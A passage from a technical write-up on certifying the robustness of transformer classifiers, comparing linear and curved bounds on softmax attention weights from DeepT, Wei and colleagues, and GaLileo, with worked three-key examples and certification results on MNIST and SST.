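with every operation on the right rounded so that the result can only be too large. The function $e^x - kx$ is convex, so its largest value on the interval is at one of the ends, and $kx + b$ is above the curve throughout. For the slope 1.175 on $[-1, 1]$ the right-hand side is 1.54328, which rounds up to 1.544. The certified margin becomes 0.781, which is sound. For a lower line with slope $k$, the verifier rounds the intercept $k(1 - \ln k)$ down in the same way.

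The later steps, including the final minimisation over the perturbation set, need the same treatment. The exponential needs extra care because the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic requires correct rounding for addition, multiplication and division but only recommends it for the exponential. A verifier therefore needs a known limit on the error of its library's exponential function, and has to include that error in the bound.

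Many verifiers skip these precautions. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, report preliminary experiments on ReLU networks in which rounding errors caused several leading verifiers to give unsound results. The verifier PyRAT does round outward on CPUs, but its GPU version loses the guarantee because it depends on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction. Where the hardware or library doesn't offer that choice, a program can still move each result to the next representable number in the safe direction, which loosens the bounds very slightly.

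## Softmax bounds built from exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal

Once each exponential has linear upper and lower bounds, a verifier can bound the softmax by relaxing the remaining operations one at a time. Shi and colleagues did this in the first transformer verifier, and Bonaert and colleagues rearranged the formula to save a step. Both methods are sound, but on wide score intervals both can give a looser upper bound on an attention weight than the constant bound from the three-key example.

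### Exponential, sum, reciprocal, product

Shi and colleagues treat the first attention weight as a product:

$$a_1 = e^{s_1} \cdot \frac{1}{T}, \qquad T = e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}.$$

They bound each exponential above by its chord and below by a capped tangent, then add these lines to get upper and lower linear bounds on $T$. From these they find a range for $T$, bound $1/T$ above and below by lines on that range, and bound the product of $e^{s_1}$ and $1/T$ above and below by planes. They use the reciprocal because they found it hard to bound a quotient of two varying quantities directly. Their planes have a closed formula, whereas an earlier verifier for recurrent networks searched for such planes by gradient descent, which is slow when every layer contains attention.

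In the three-key example, each score lies in $[-1, 1]$. At the centre of the box, all scores are 0, $T$ is 3 and the weight is $1/3$. The lines for the exponential bound $T$ between 3.00 and 4.63 at this point. If interval arithmetic supplies the range $[1.104, 8.155]$ for $T$, the lines for the reciprocal bound $1/T$ between 0.216 and 0.695, and the planes for the product then bound the weight between 0.157 and 1.32.

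That upper bound is useless because no weight exceeds 1, and it is even looser at some other scores. If all three scores rise from 0 to 1, the weight stays at $1/3$ but its upper bound rises to 2.26. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, but the bound doesn't preserve this property because the decomposition relaxes $e^{s_1}$ once in the numerator and again in the denominator.

Where the range for $T$ comes from matters even more. Shi and colleagues cap the tangents to keep the lower line for $T$ positive, so they can take the range from the lines themselves. On $[-1, 1]$ the smallest value of that lower line is only 0.03, so $1/T$ could be as large as 34, and the upper bound on the weight at the centre is roughly 50. A verifier searching for the largest radius it can certify would normally fail before the scores became this uncertain.

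Shi and colleagues propagate these bounds forward through the attention layer as linear functions of the perturbed words only. Each attention output depends on every position, so a purely backward procedure must store coefficients for every pair of positions. With $n$ positions and $m$ sub-layers, this requires on the order of $m^2n^2$ matrices, compared with $m^2n$ when bounds are propagated forward through the attention layers and backward through the rest.

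### Rewriting the weight with score differences

Bonaert and colleagues avoid the product in DeepT by using the form of the weight whose numerator doesn't vary, as in the three-key example. With $\delta_j = s_j - s_1$, it is

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{Z}, \qquad Z = 1 + \sum_{j=2}^n e^{\delta_j}.$$

The documentation of boundlab, a library that reimplements DeepT's rules, lists the remaining operations as subtraction, exponential, sum and reciprocal. Subtraction and addition are linear, so only the exponentials and one reciprocal need relaxing. However, the number of exponentials for a row of 32 scores rises from 32 in the original formula to 992, because each of the 32 weights requires 31 differences.

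The rewriting helps most when the verifier tracks how scores vary together, as DeepT's zonotopes can. A linear layer transforms the centre and the weights of the noise symbols exactly. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) states this rule formally. The range of a value is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

Suppose the three scores are

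$$s_j = 0.9\,\varepsilon_0 + 0.1\,\varepsilon_j, \qquad j = 1, 2, 3,$$

where each noise symbol ranges over $[-1, 1]$. Each score still has the interval $[-1, 1]$. In the difference $s_2 - s_1 = 0.1\,\varepsilon_2 - 0.1\,\varepsilon_1$ the shared symbol cancels, leaving the interval $[-0.2, 0.2]$ instead of the $[-2, 2]$ that a score box gives. The exponentials then need relaxing only on this short interval. In the formula with a product, each exponential has to be relaxed on all of $[-1, 1]$ before anything can cancel.

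When the scores are independent, using differences introduces a small loss of precision. In the three-key example, $\delta_2 = 2$ forces $s_1 = -1$, so $\delta_3$ cannot be negative. A verifier that keeps only an interval for each difference still allows $\delta_2 = 2$ together with $\delta_3 = -2$.

### Lines for the reciprocal

The reciprocal is convex for positive $Z$, so its best upper line is again the chord and every tangent is a sound lower line. On a range $[Z_-, Z_+]$ with $Z_- > 0$, the chord is

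$$\frac{1}{Z_-} + \frac{1}{Z_+} - \frac{Z}{Z_-Z_+},$$

which equals $1/Z_-$ at the left end and $1/Z_+$ at the right. The tangent that touches the curve at $\tau$ is

$$\frac{1}{\tau} - \frac{Z - \tau}{\tau^2} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(2 - \frac{Z}{\tau}\right).$$

The tangent parallel to the chord has $1/\tau^2 = 1/(Z_-Z_+)$, so it touches at $\tau = \sqrt{Z_-Z_+}$. The gap between chord and curve is largest at the same point:

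$$\frac{1}{Z_-} + \frac{1}{Z_+} - \frac{2}{\sqrt{Z_-Z_+}} = \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{Z_-}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{Z_+}}\right)^2.$$

This gap depends mainly on $Z_-$, the left end of the range. It never exceeds $1/Z_-$, however large $Z_+$ is, but it grows without limit as $Z_-$ approaches zero.

A lower bound on an attention weight should not be negative. The tangent falls to zero at $Z = 2\tau$, so it stays non-negative on the whole range only if $\tau \ge Z_+/2$. Wei and colleagues therefore use

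$$\tau = \max\left(\sqrt{Z_-Z_+},\; \frac{Z_+}{2}\right),$$

in which the second term takes over once $Z_+$ is more than four times $Z_-$. The source code of boundlab includes the same kind of constraint and explains that it keeps the bounds from exploding when the lower end of the range is close to zero. Shi and colleagues need no such rule. They touch the curve at the midpoint $(Z_- + Z_+)/2$, which is always above $Z_+/2$.

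Zonotopes need the upper and lower lines to have the same slope, and *PaRoT* (2020) uses the slope of the chord for any convex or concave function. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, had already presented a zonotope verifier for networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. DeepT extends zonotopes to the operations of a transformer, including softmax and the dot product.

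### The composed bounds

Wei and colleagues combine the two verifiers into one pair of linear bounds, with DeepT's formula and tangent points but separate upper and lower slopes. Suppose each difference $\delta_j$ lies in $[l_j, u_j]$, let $c_j$ be the chord of the exponential on that interval, and let $d_j$ be the capped tangent point. Adding the lines gives

$$\underline{Z}(\delta) = 1 + \sum_{j=2}^n e^{d_j}(1 + \delta_j - d_j) \;\le\; Z \;\le\; 1 + \sum_{j=2}^n c_j(\delta_j) = \overline{Z}(\delta).$$

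The range of $Z$ comes from the lowest value of the lower line and the highest value of the upper one:

$$Z_- = 1 + \sum_{j=2}^n e^{d_j}(1 + l_j - d_j), \qquad Z_+ = 1 + \sum_{j=2}^n e^{u_j}.$$

The upper bound on $Z$ is exact, because a chord meets the curve at its endpoints. The lower bound is generally below the true minimum of $Z$.

The last step substitutes the bounds on $Z$ into the lines for the reciprocal. Those lines slope downwards, so the upper bound on the weight takes the lower line for $Z$, and the lower bound takes the upper line:

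$$L(\delta) = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(2 - \frac{\overline{Z}(\delta)}{\tau}\right), \qquad U(\delta) = \frac{1}{Z_-} + \frac{1}{Z_+} - \frac{\underline{Z}(\delta)}{Z_-Z_+}.$$

Both are linear in the scores, so a linear bound propagation method such as CROWN can use them without further changes.

In the three-key example, each difference lies in $[-2, 2]$. The cap puts the tangent point at $-1$, so the lower line is $0.368(\delta_j + 2)$, which is zero at the left end. This gives $Z_- = 1$, $Z_+ = 15.78$ and $\tau = 7.89$. In terms of the scores, the composed bounds are

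$$0.117 + 0.058\,s_1 - 0.029\,(s_2 + s_3) \;\le\; a_1 \;\le\; 0.907 + 0.047\,s_1 - 0.023\,(s_2 + s_3).$$

At equal scores the true weight is $1/3$. The linear bounds there are 0.117 and 0.907, and the constant bounds from the same intervals are 0.063 and 0.787. At this point the linear lower bound is tighter than the constant one, but the linear upper bound is looser.

The constant upper bound of 0.787 is tighter than the upper line at every point of the box, not only where the scores are equal. The line's minimum is 0.813, at $s = (-1, 1, 1)$, where the true weight is 0.063. The lower line is tighter than the constant lower bound wherever $s_2 + s_3 - 2s_1$, which ranges from $-4$ to 4 over the box, is below about 1.82.

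On narrower score intervals the composed bounds are much better.

| Interval for each score | Constant bounds | Composed bounds at equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| $[-0.1, 0.1]$ | 0.290 to 0.379 | 0.329 to 0.340 |
| $[-0.25, 0.25]$ | 0.233 to 0.452 | 0.303 to 0.387 |
| $[-0.5, 0.5]$ | 0.155 to 0.576 | 0.227 to 0.689 |
| $[-1, 1]$ | 0.063 to 0.787 | 0.117 to 0.907 |

The first row also applies to the three correlated scores above. Each score ranges over $[-1, 1]$, but their differences lie in $[-0.2, 0.2]$, so the upper bound at equal scores is 0.340 instead of 0.907.

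The upper line becomes worse than the constant somewhere between the second and third rows. The cap starts to bind in the same region, when the interval for the differences is about 1.75 wide and the interval for the scores is about half that.

### Where the slack enters

The upper bound of 0.907 is 0.573 above the true weight. Replacing one exact quantity at a time shows where this comes from.

| Calculation at equal scores | Upper bound on $a_1$ |
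|---|---|
| Exact reciprocal of the exact sum | 0.333 |
| Chord of the reciprocal on the true range of $Z$, $[1.27, 15.78]$ | 0.701 |
| Chord on the range taken from the lines, $[1, 15.78]$ | 0.873 |
| The same chord, with tangents in place of the exponentials | 0.907 |

Most of the loss comes from the chord of the reciprocal, which runs from a steep part of the curve to a nearly flat one and so is far above the curve in between. The second largest loss comes from the range of $Z$. The tangents understate its smallest value by 0.27, but the reciprocal is steep there, so this adds 0.17 to the upper bound. Substituting the tangents in the verifier's last step accounts for only 0.03.

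Taking the range from interval arithmetic avoids the second loss and makes the cap unnecessary. With the midpoint tangent, the upper bound at equal scores is then 0.701.

On the lower side, almost all the slack comes from the exponentials. Their chords give $Z$ as 8.52 instead of 3, and the exact reciprocal of 8.52 is 0.1173. The tangent to the reciprocal touches at 7.89, close to 8.52, so it lowers the result only to 0.1166. Because the reciprocal is flat for large $Z$, the error of 5.5 in $Z$ lowers the bound on the weight by only 0.22. A non-negative lower bound can also never be off by more than the weight itself, whereas an upper bound on a small weight can be off by much more.

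Wei and colleagues explain the failure of the upper bound algebraically. When every tangent is capped, each lower line is zero at the left end of its interval, so $Z_- = 1$ and the upper bound simplifies to

$$U(\delta) = 1 - \frac{1}{Z_+}\sum_{j=2}^n e^{l_j + 1}(\delta_j - l_j).$$

At $\delta = l$ the bound equals 1, which is uninformative because no softmax weight exceeds 1. For other values of $\delta$, the bound falls below 1 only when the sum is large. In the three-key example, the sum would have to reach 3.36, but it cannot exceed 2.94.

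Adding keys makes this worse because it increases $Z_+$ and lowers the typical weight. With 16 keys and every score in $[-1, 1]$, the true weight at equal scores is 0.0625 and the constant upper bound is 0.33, but the composed upper bound is 0.90.

Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in random score boxes. They generated 100 boxes for each setting and drew 1,000 score vectors from each. With 16 scores that could each vary by 1 in either direction, and for a weight that tended to be small, the linear upper bound's average gap was at least ten times the constant bound's. With 128 scores, it was more than a hundred times as large. When the scores could vary by only 0.2, the linear upper bound was better than the constant, and the linear lower bound improved on its constant in the main experiment as well.

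Keeping the constant bounds as well remedies this with little extra computation. A constant is a line with slope zero, so linear bound propagation can use it whenever it gives a better result. Convex programs can include both constraints at once, and Wei and colleagues found that adding the constant bounds there improved on the linear bounds considerably.

The single slope loosens the bounds more in a zonotope. If the three scores have independent noise symbols, the same capped tangent points give bounds of 0.024 and 0.976 at equal scores. Both are looser than the constants, but they are still finite and sound. DeepT therefore had a sound treatment of softmax on sets of inputs in 2021, although it can be very loose on wide sets, and *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* goes too far in stating that the literature had none.

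The losses compound for two reasons. First, each step is bounded over a range that the previous step has already widened, so its chord spans more of the curve than necessary. Second, a chord is exact at the ends of its interval, while a tangent is exact at one point, usually inside the interval, so composing the two may give a bound that is not exact anywhere. In the three-key example, the composed upper bound exceeds the true weight by at least 0.21 everywhere in the box.

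Looser bounds on the attention weights also widen the intervals for the next layer's scores, and the softmax bounds there widen faster than the intervals do. Doubling the score interval from $[-0.25, 0.25]$ to $[-0.5, 0.5]$ increases the distance between the two composed bounds at equal scores from 0.085 to 0.462, more than fivefold. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (*GaLileo*, 2024) blame this accumulated looseness for the trivial results of earlier verifiers on transformers with several attention layers. They trace it to relaxing the exponential and reciprocal separately, which ignores the combined effect of the softmax inputs.

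### Using the fact that the weights sum to 1

Shi and colleagues did not use the constraint that the softmax weights sum to 1, but Bonaert and colleagues imposed it in DeepT. In a zonotope, this constraint is a linear equation in the noise symbols. Excluding the combinations of symbol values that violate it can narrow the ranges of the symbols and of every value that depends on them.

A simpler version works with the composed linear bounds. Since $a_1 = 1 - a_2 - a_3$, any lower bounds on the other two weights give an upper bound on the first. By symmetry, the lower lines for $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the one above with the scores exchanged, and subtracting both from 1 gives

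$$a_1 \;\le\; 0.767 + 0.058\,s_1 - 0.029\,(s_2 + s_3).$$

At equal scores this is 0.767, compared with 0.907 before and 0.787 for the constant. It improves on the earlier bound because the lower bounds were tighter than the upper ones, and the weights must sum to 1, so lower bounds on two weights give an upper bound on the third. The same step doesn't improve the lower bounds here. At equal scores, the upper bounds on two weights add up to 1.81, and subtracting that from 1 gives a negative lower bound on the third.

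With 16 keys, the same calculation lowers the upper bound at equal scores from 0.90 to 0.74. That is still far above the constant 0.33, so the constraint can't replace the other repairs.

### What the first verifier certified

Besides the Yelp models described earlier, Shi and colleagues trained transformers on movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Each model had one to three layers, four attention heads and hidden vectors of length 256. They correctly classified about 91.5% of Yelp reviews and 83 to 84% of SST examples. The study left out large pretrained models such as BERT because they were too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

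The table gives the certified radius as a percentage of the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction, averaged over ten examples, for three ways of measuring how far a word vector moves.

| Dataset | Layers | Sum of absolute changes | Euclidean distance | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 13% | 48% | 27% |
| Yelp | 2 | 3% | 14% | 8% |
| Yelp | 3 | 2% | 7% | 3% |
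| SST | 1 | 30% | 69% | 32% |
| SST | 2 | 24% | 50% | 23% |
| SST | 3 | 13% | 29% | 13% |

The values in every column fall with depth, as expected when errors compound. They fall much more steeply on Yelp than on SST, although the architectures are the same, so the number of layers alone doesn't determine how loose the bounds are.

Finding the nearest word means trying the whole vocabulary, which becomes impractical for two words at once because there are so many pairs. The verifier still certified a radius when two words were perturbed, averaging a Euclidean radius on Yelp of 0.290 for one layer, 0.078 for two and 0.035 for three. Interval bounds gave 0.00012 for one layer and less than a billionth for three.

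A prediction may be sensitive to a word whose certified radius is small relative to the length of its vector. Shi and colleagues used this to pick the most and least important words in each of 100 SST sentences, using a one-layer model. They scored each pick by how far its human sentiment label was from neutral. The words picked as most important averaged 0.57, compared with 0.47 for words picked by the size of the gradient. The words picked as least important averaged 0.01, compared with 0.40 for the gradient method. Loose bounds can therefore still rank words sensibly, at least in a shallow model.

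### What DeepT and the combined bounds certified

DeepT's 28-fold gain in average certified radius may come as much from how it represents the input as from its softmax formula. The noise symbols of an ordinary zonotope vary independently, so it can represent a box exactly but not a Euclidean ball. Bonaert and colleagues introduced a multi-norm zonotope, which can also represent perturbations bounded in Euclidean distance or in the sum of absolute changes. For a word vector with 256 entries, enclosing a Euclidean ball in a box can overstate the range of a linear function by up to a factor of $\sqrt{256} = 16$.

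DeepT was also the first verifier to certify transformers on long sequences against synonym attacks, in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Checking each version separately quickly becomes impractical, since a sentence with four synonyms for each of twelve words has $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, versions. Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT has a high success rate on sequences for which enumeration would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as DeepT does.

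Zhang, Shen and colleagues describe DeepT as more precise than the method of Shi and colleagues but slower. DeepT limits computation by reducing the number of noise symbols, which would otherwise grow with every relaxed operation.

Wei and colleagues later tested the combined linear bounds on three small attention-based image classifiers trained on MNIST digits to resist attacks. They tried to certify the first 500 test images.

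| Network | Accuracy | Certified at 4/256 per pixel | At 5/256 | At 6/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.2% | 74.0% | 67.8% | 61.2% |
| Medium | 98.2% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% |
| Large | 99% | 42.0% | 13.0% | 1.6% |

The most accurate network was the hardest to certify, at least partly because the bounds were loose. Tighter softmax bounds from the same study certified 70.8% of the images for the large network at 4/256, with the network unchanged. On a transformer for SST with 74% accuracy, the combined linear bounds certified 68.8% of examples when each coordinate of the embedding could move by 0.02, and 26.4% at 0.16.

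## Bounding the softmax as a single function

The composed bounds replace each curve with straight lines before moving on to the next operation. Wei and colleagues keep the bounds curved while composing them and linearize only the final result. This requires the lower bound to be a convex function of the scores and the upper bound to be a concave one. A tangent plane, the equivalent of a tangent line for several scores, then never rises above the lower bound or falls below the upper bound it touches, so it also bounds softmax. A verifier that uses a convex solver can use the curved bounds directly.

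Wei and colleagues derive two families of such bounds. One keeps the decomposition into exponentials and a reciprocal (ER), and the other uses the logarithm of the weight, which is the negative of a log-sum-exp (LSE).

### Exponential-reciprocal bounds

As before, $a_1 = 1/Z$ with $Z = 1 + \sum_{j\ge2} e^{\delta_j}$, where $\delta_j = s_j - s_1$ lies in $[l_j, u_j]$. The constant bounds on the weight are $\underline a$ and $\overline a$, which are 0.063 and 0.787 in the three-key example, so the true range of $Z$ is $[1/\overline a,\, 1/\underline a]$.

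For the lower bound, replace each exponential by its chord. This gives the linear function $\overline Z(\delta) \ge Z$, and therefore

$$L^{\mathrm{ER}} = \frac{1}{\overline Z(\delta)} \le a_1.$$

The reciprocal of a positive linear function is convex, so the reciprocal needs no relaxation here. For the upper bound, take the chord of the reciprocal on the true range of $Z$ and leave the exponentials as they are:

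$$U^{\mathrm{ER}} = \overline a + \underline a - \overline a\,\underline a\,Z(\delta) \ge a_1.$$

$Z$ is convex and has a negative coefficient, so this bound is concave.

Wei and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that both bounds are at least as tight as the composed lines everywhere in the box. The composed lower line is a tangent to the reciprocal, evaluated at $\overline Z$, so it lies below the reciprocal there. The upper bound can be written as $U^{\mathrm{ER}} = \overline a\,(1 - \underline a Z) + \underline a$. The composed upper line has the same form, with a larger number in place of $\overline a$ and a smaller one in place of $Z$. Since $1 - \underline a Z$ is never negative, both changes raise the bound.

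At equal scores in the three-key example, the upper bound falls from 0.907 to 0.701. The lower bound stays at 0.117.

A tangent plane to either ER bound is also a composed bound, but with better settings. The older method produces the plane for $U^{\mathrm{ER}}$ if the verifier uses the true range of $Z$ and places every tangent point at the chosen score vector. For this family, the improvement therefore comes from choosing the range and tangent points well, and linearizing only once is a convenient way to do that.

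### The log-sum-exp upper bound

The logarithm of the weight is $r = -\ln Z$. A log-sum-exp is convex, so $r$ is concave in the scores, which is the shape an upper bound needs. The weight is $e^r$ with $r$ between $\ln\underline a$ and $\ln\overline a$, and the only relaxation is the chord of the exponential on that interval:

$$U^{\mathrm{LSE}} = (1-\theta)\,\overline a + \theta\,\underline a, \qquad \theta = \frac{\ln Z - \ln Z_{\min}}{\ln Z_{\max} - \ln Z_{\min}},$$

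where $Z_{\min} = 1/\overline a$ and $Z_{\max} = 1/\underline a$. Ataei makes the same change of variable in the conic certificate, which bounds each attention weight through its logarithm.

The ER bound has the same form, with $Z$ in place of $\ln Z$ throughout the formula for $\theta$. Because the logarithm is concave, $\ln Z$ is always at least as far through its range as $Z$ is through its own. The LSE bound therefore puts at least as much weight on the smaller constant $\underline a$ as the ER bound does. This proves the first half of Theorem 2, that $U^{\mathrm{LSE}} \le U^{\mathrm{ER}}$ for any number of keys.

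When the scores in the three-key example are equal, $Z = 3$, and $Z$ can range from 1.27 to 15.78. This value is 12% of the way up the range of $Z$ but 34% of the way up the range of $\ln Z$. Using $\ln Z$ instead of $Z$ lowers the upper bound at this point from 0.701 to 0.540. Over the whole box, it reduces the largest gap between the bound and the true weight from 0.404 to 0.210.

The factor of about two can be derived for small boxes. If $\ln Z$ varies over a short interval of width $h$, the largest gap of the chord is about $h^2a_1/8$ for the exponential and $2h^2a_1/8$ for the reciprocal, so the LSE gap approaches half the ER gap as the box shrinks. Wei and colleagues measured average gaps on the random score boxes described earlier and also found a factor of about 2, which varied little between 2 and 128 keys.

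### Lower bounds from the logarithm

The lower bound is harder because $-\ln Z$ is concave, and a lower bound has to be convex. With two keys there is only one difference $\delta$, and the chord of $-\ln(1+e^\delta)$ solves the problem. Taking the exponential of that chord gives

$$L^{\mathrm{LSE}_2} = \underline a^{\,t}\;\overline a^{\,1-t}, \qquad t = \frac{\delta - l}{u - l}.$$

This is a weighted geometric mean of the two constant bounds. For two keys, $L^{\mathrm{ER}}$ is the harmonic mean with the same weights, so it never exceeds the geometric mean. This inequality is the second half of Theorem 2, though the last line of the published proof prints it reversed. With $\delta$ in $[-2, 2]$ and equal scores, the true weight is 0.5, the geometric mean gives 0.324 and the harmonic mean gives 0.210.

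For more keys, Wei and colleagues write $\ln a_1 = s_1 - \ln\sum_j e^{s_j}$ and replace each exponential by its chord $C_j$ on that score's own interval. Exponentiating gives

$$L^{\mathrm{LSE}} = \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_j C_j(s_j)}.$$

The numerator stays exact. In the three-key example, the chords span intervals of width 2, while the ER chords span intervals of width 4. The bound is 0.216 at equal scores, and it is exact at every corner of the score box because each chord meets its curve at both ends.

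The second version, $L^{\mathrm{LSE}*}$, measures every score relative to the key $m$ whose interval has the highest midpoint. Let $\dot C_j$ be the chord of $e^{s_j - s_m}$ on the interval for that difference. Then

$$L^{\mathrm{LSE}*} = \frac{e^{s_1 - s_m}}{1 + \sum_{j\ne m}\dot C_j(s_j - s_m)}.$$

The differences are mostly negative, where the exponential is nearly flat and a chord stays close to it. However, their intervals are usually wider than those of the scores. When $m = 1$, this bound equals $L^{\mathrm{ER}}$.

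With more than two keys, no ordering of these lower bounds always holds. In another example with three keys, the first score ranges over $[3, 5]$ and the other two over $[-1, 1]$. The table gives the lower bounds at the centre of each box.

| Weight | True value | $L^{\mathrm{ER}}$ | $L^{\mathrm{LSE}}$ | $L^{\mathrm{LSE}*}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any key, all scores in $[-1, 1]$ | 0.333 | 0.117 | 0.216 | 0.117 |
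| Dominant key, score in $[3, 5]$ | 0.965 | 0.879 | 0.625 | 0.879 |
| Either of the other two keys | 0.0177 | 0.0048 | 0.0115 | 0.0161 |

$L^{\mathrm{LSE}}$ is loose on the dominant weight because it relaxes $e^{s_1}$ in the denominator while keeping it exact in the numerator. That exponential makes up most of the denominator, so nearly all of its chord error carries over to the ratio. The other two bounds divide out $e^{s_1}$ before relaxing anything.

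The bounds that use differences are also tighter when scores are correlated. In the earlier example with a shared noise symbol, where the differences stayed within $[-0.2, 0.2]$, $L^{\mathrm{ER}}$ gives 0.329 at equal scores, while $L^{\mathrm{LSE}}$ still gives 0.216 because it uses only the individual score intervals.

The proved results for any number of keys are therefore

$$L^{\mathrm{lin}} \le L^{\mathrm{ER}} \le a_1 \le U^{\mathrm{LSE}} \le U^{\mathrm{ER}} \le U^{\mathrm{lin}},$$

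where "lin" stands for the composed lines. The random boxes show a similar pattern to the table for the lower bounds. $L^{\mathrm{LSE}}$ was better when the largest weight averaged below about 0.8, and $L^{\mathrm{LSE}*}$ when it averaged above about 0.9. For small weights, the better of the two had an average gap at least 2.5 times smaller than that of $L^{\mathrm{ER}}$. For a dominant weight above 0.9 there was no improvement, since $L^{\mathrm{LSE}*}$ and $L^{\mathrm{ER}}$ coincide. Wei and colleagues also tried a lower bound that extends the two-key formula more directly, but it never beat the better of the other two.

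### Straightening the bounds

Linear bound propagation needs planes. The tangent plane to a bound $f$ at a score vector $c$ is

$$f(c) + \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j}(c)\,(s_j - c_j).$$

Wei and colleagues give closed formulas for all the derivatives and always touch the bound at the midpoint of the score box. For the LSE pair in the three-key example this gives

$$0.216 + 0.161\,s_1 - 0.055\,(s_2+s_3) \;\le\; a_1 \;\le\; 0.540 + 0.192\,s_1 - 0.096\,(s_2+s_3).$$

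At equal scores these planes are 0.324 apart, compared with 0.790 for the composed lines. The planes are looser towards the corners. At $s = (-1, 1, 1)$ the lower plane is at $-0.055$, although softmax weights are never negative, and at $s = (1, -1, -1)$ the upper plane is at 0.923, above the constant upper bound of 0.787. The constant bounds are therefore still worth keeping alongside the planes.

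The ordering in Theorem 2 holds for the curves but not necessarily for the planes. The plane for $U^{\mathrm{ER}}$ is flatter than the one for $U^{\mathrm{LSE}}$, and its value at $s = (1, -1, -1)$ is lower, at 0.900. If the rest of the network moves the worst case towards that corner, the ER plane gives the better certificate even though it comes from the looser curve.

The plane can touch $U^{\mathrm{LSE}}$ at points other than the midpoint. For example, a plane that touches it at $(1, -1, -1)$ never exceeds 0.787 on the box. A verifier could search for the best point by gradient descent, as with the tangent points of a single exponential. This search requires differentiable bounds, which the auto_LiRPA library computes.

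In the random boxes, replacing the curved bounds with planes loosened them only slightly for upper bounds on small weights and lower bounds on large ones. The loss was much greater for lower bounds on small weights and upper bounds on large ones. In those cases, the planes' average gap never fell below about 30% of the constant bound's gap, while the curves' average gap fell much lower.

### Certified images and sentences

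Wei and colleagues put the planes into a CROWN-style verifier and ran it on the same three MNIST attention networks and test images used for the composed lines. The LSE* column pairs $U^{\mathrm{LSE}}$ with $L^{\mathrm{LSE}*}$, the LSE column pairs it with $L^{\mathrm{LSE}}$, and the ER column uses both ER bounds. Each entry is the percentage of images that the verifier certified.

| Network | Change per pixel | Composed lines | LSE* | LSE | ER |
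|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4/256 | 74.0 | 84.0 | 79.4 | 83.6 |
| Small | 5/256 | 67.8 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Small | 6/256 | 61.2 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| Medium | 4/256 | 60.0 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| Medium | 5/256 | 30.0 | 71.6 | 69.2 | 62.4 |
| Medium | 6/256 | 11.0 | 46.0 | 39.4 | 34.2 |
| Large | 4/256 | 42.0 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 65.0 |
| Large | 5/256 | 13.0 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Large | 6/256 | 1.6 | 11.6 | 3.6 | 6.2 |

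LSE* certified the most images in every row, and on the medium network at 5/256 it raised the certified share from 30.0% to 71.6%. ER already achieves most of the gain over the composed lines, so a large part of the old method's weakness came from how it set its range and tangent points.

On the transformer for SST sentiment, the same change made almost no difference.

| Change per coordinate | Composed lines | LSE* | LSE | ER |
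|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 0.06 | 56.6 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| 0.10 | 45.0 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| 0.14 | 31.8 | 33.6 | 34.0 | 33.0 |
| 0.16 | 26.4 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 26.8 |

The largest gain at any of the eight perturbation sizes they tried was 2.2 percentage points, and here LSE did slightly better than LSE*.

The size of the attention block can't explain the difference, because the SST model uses the same block as the small MNIST network, which gained 10 to 15 points. The scores in the SST model may vary too little for the choice of softmax bound to matter, or other parts of the verifier may lose so much precision that a tighter softmax bound rarely changes the outcome. Wei and colleagues report neither the score intervals nor how many of the remaining sentences an attack can break, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

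These models also attend over very few positions, with two in the small MNIST network and the SST model and four in the other two networks. With two positions, softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. The random boxes went up to 128 keys, but the certified networks don't test the bounds near that length.

On the small network, LSE certified fewer images than ER at every perturbation size, although Theorem 2 ranks the two-key LSE bound above ER. This may be because the theorem doesn't apply to planes. The LSE and LSE* columns also differ, but with two keys they would be identical if both had used the geometric-mean bound that the theorem covers.

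Since no bound is always best, Wei and colleagues suggest running several and keeping the best result. LSE certified 9 instances that LSE* missed and 77 that ER missed. Wei and colleagues count 2,628 of 4,500 instances certified by at least one of the four methods, compared with 2,572 for LSE* alone. But the percentages in their table work out to 2,837 instances for LSE*, so the figures can't all be right and the benefit of combining the methods is uncertain.

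A verifier can also tighten chord bounds by splitting the range of a score into smaller intervals. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a separate chord on each of $P$ intervals, which makes the error in the weight's upper bound fall in proportion to $1/P^2$. It needs no softmax bound to determine which key receives the most attention, because that depends only on the scores.

### GaLileo: planes from the corners of the box

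In GaLileo, Zhang, Shen and colleagues also bound softmax in one step, but they construct the planes without first deriving a curved bound. They present this as the first linear relaxation of a function of $n$ variables such as softmax, although the tangent planes Wei and colleagues published a year earlier are also such relaxations. The GaLileo experiments don't compare against those planes.

The bounds are designed to avoid a growing number of cases. Softmax is S-shaped in each score, so the three cases for such a function (convex, concave or mixed) could become $3^n$ cases for $n$ scores together, or about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ for a row of 32 scores.

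GaLileo first changes the sign of every score except $s_1$, which gives variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in which the weight $f$ only rises. It is then smallest at the corner $l$, where every variable is at its lower end, and largest at the opposite corner $u$. The lower plane passes through the true value at $l$, and its slope in direction $j$ is

$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(l),\;\; \frac{f(l \text{ with } x_j \text{ raised to } u_j) - f(l)}{u_j - l_j}\right\}.$$

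The second quantity is the slope of the chord along one edge of the box. The upper plane follows the same rule starting from $u$. Each slope depends on a single edge, so $n$ scores give $2n$ cases, or 64 for a row of 32 scores.

In the three-key example the planes are

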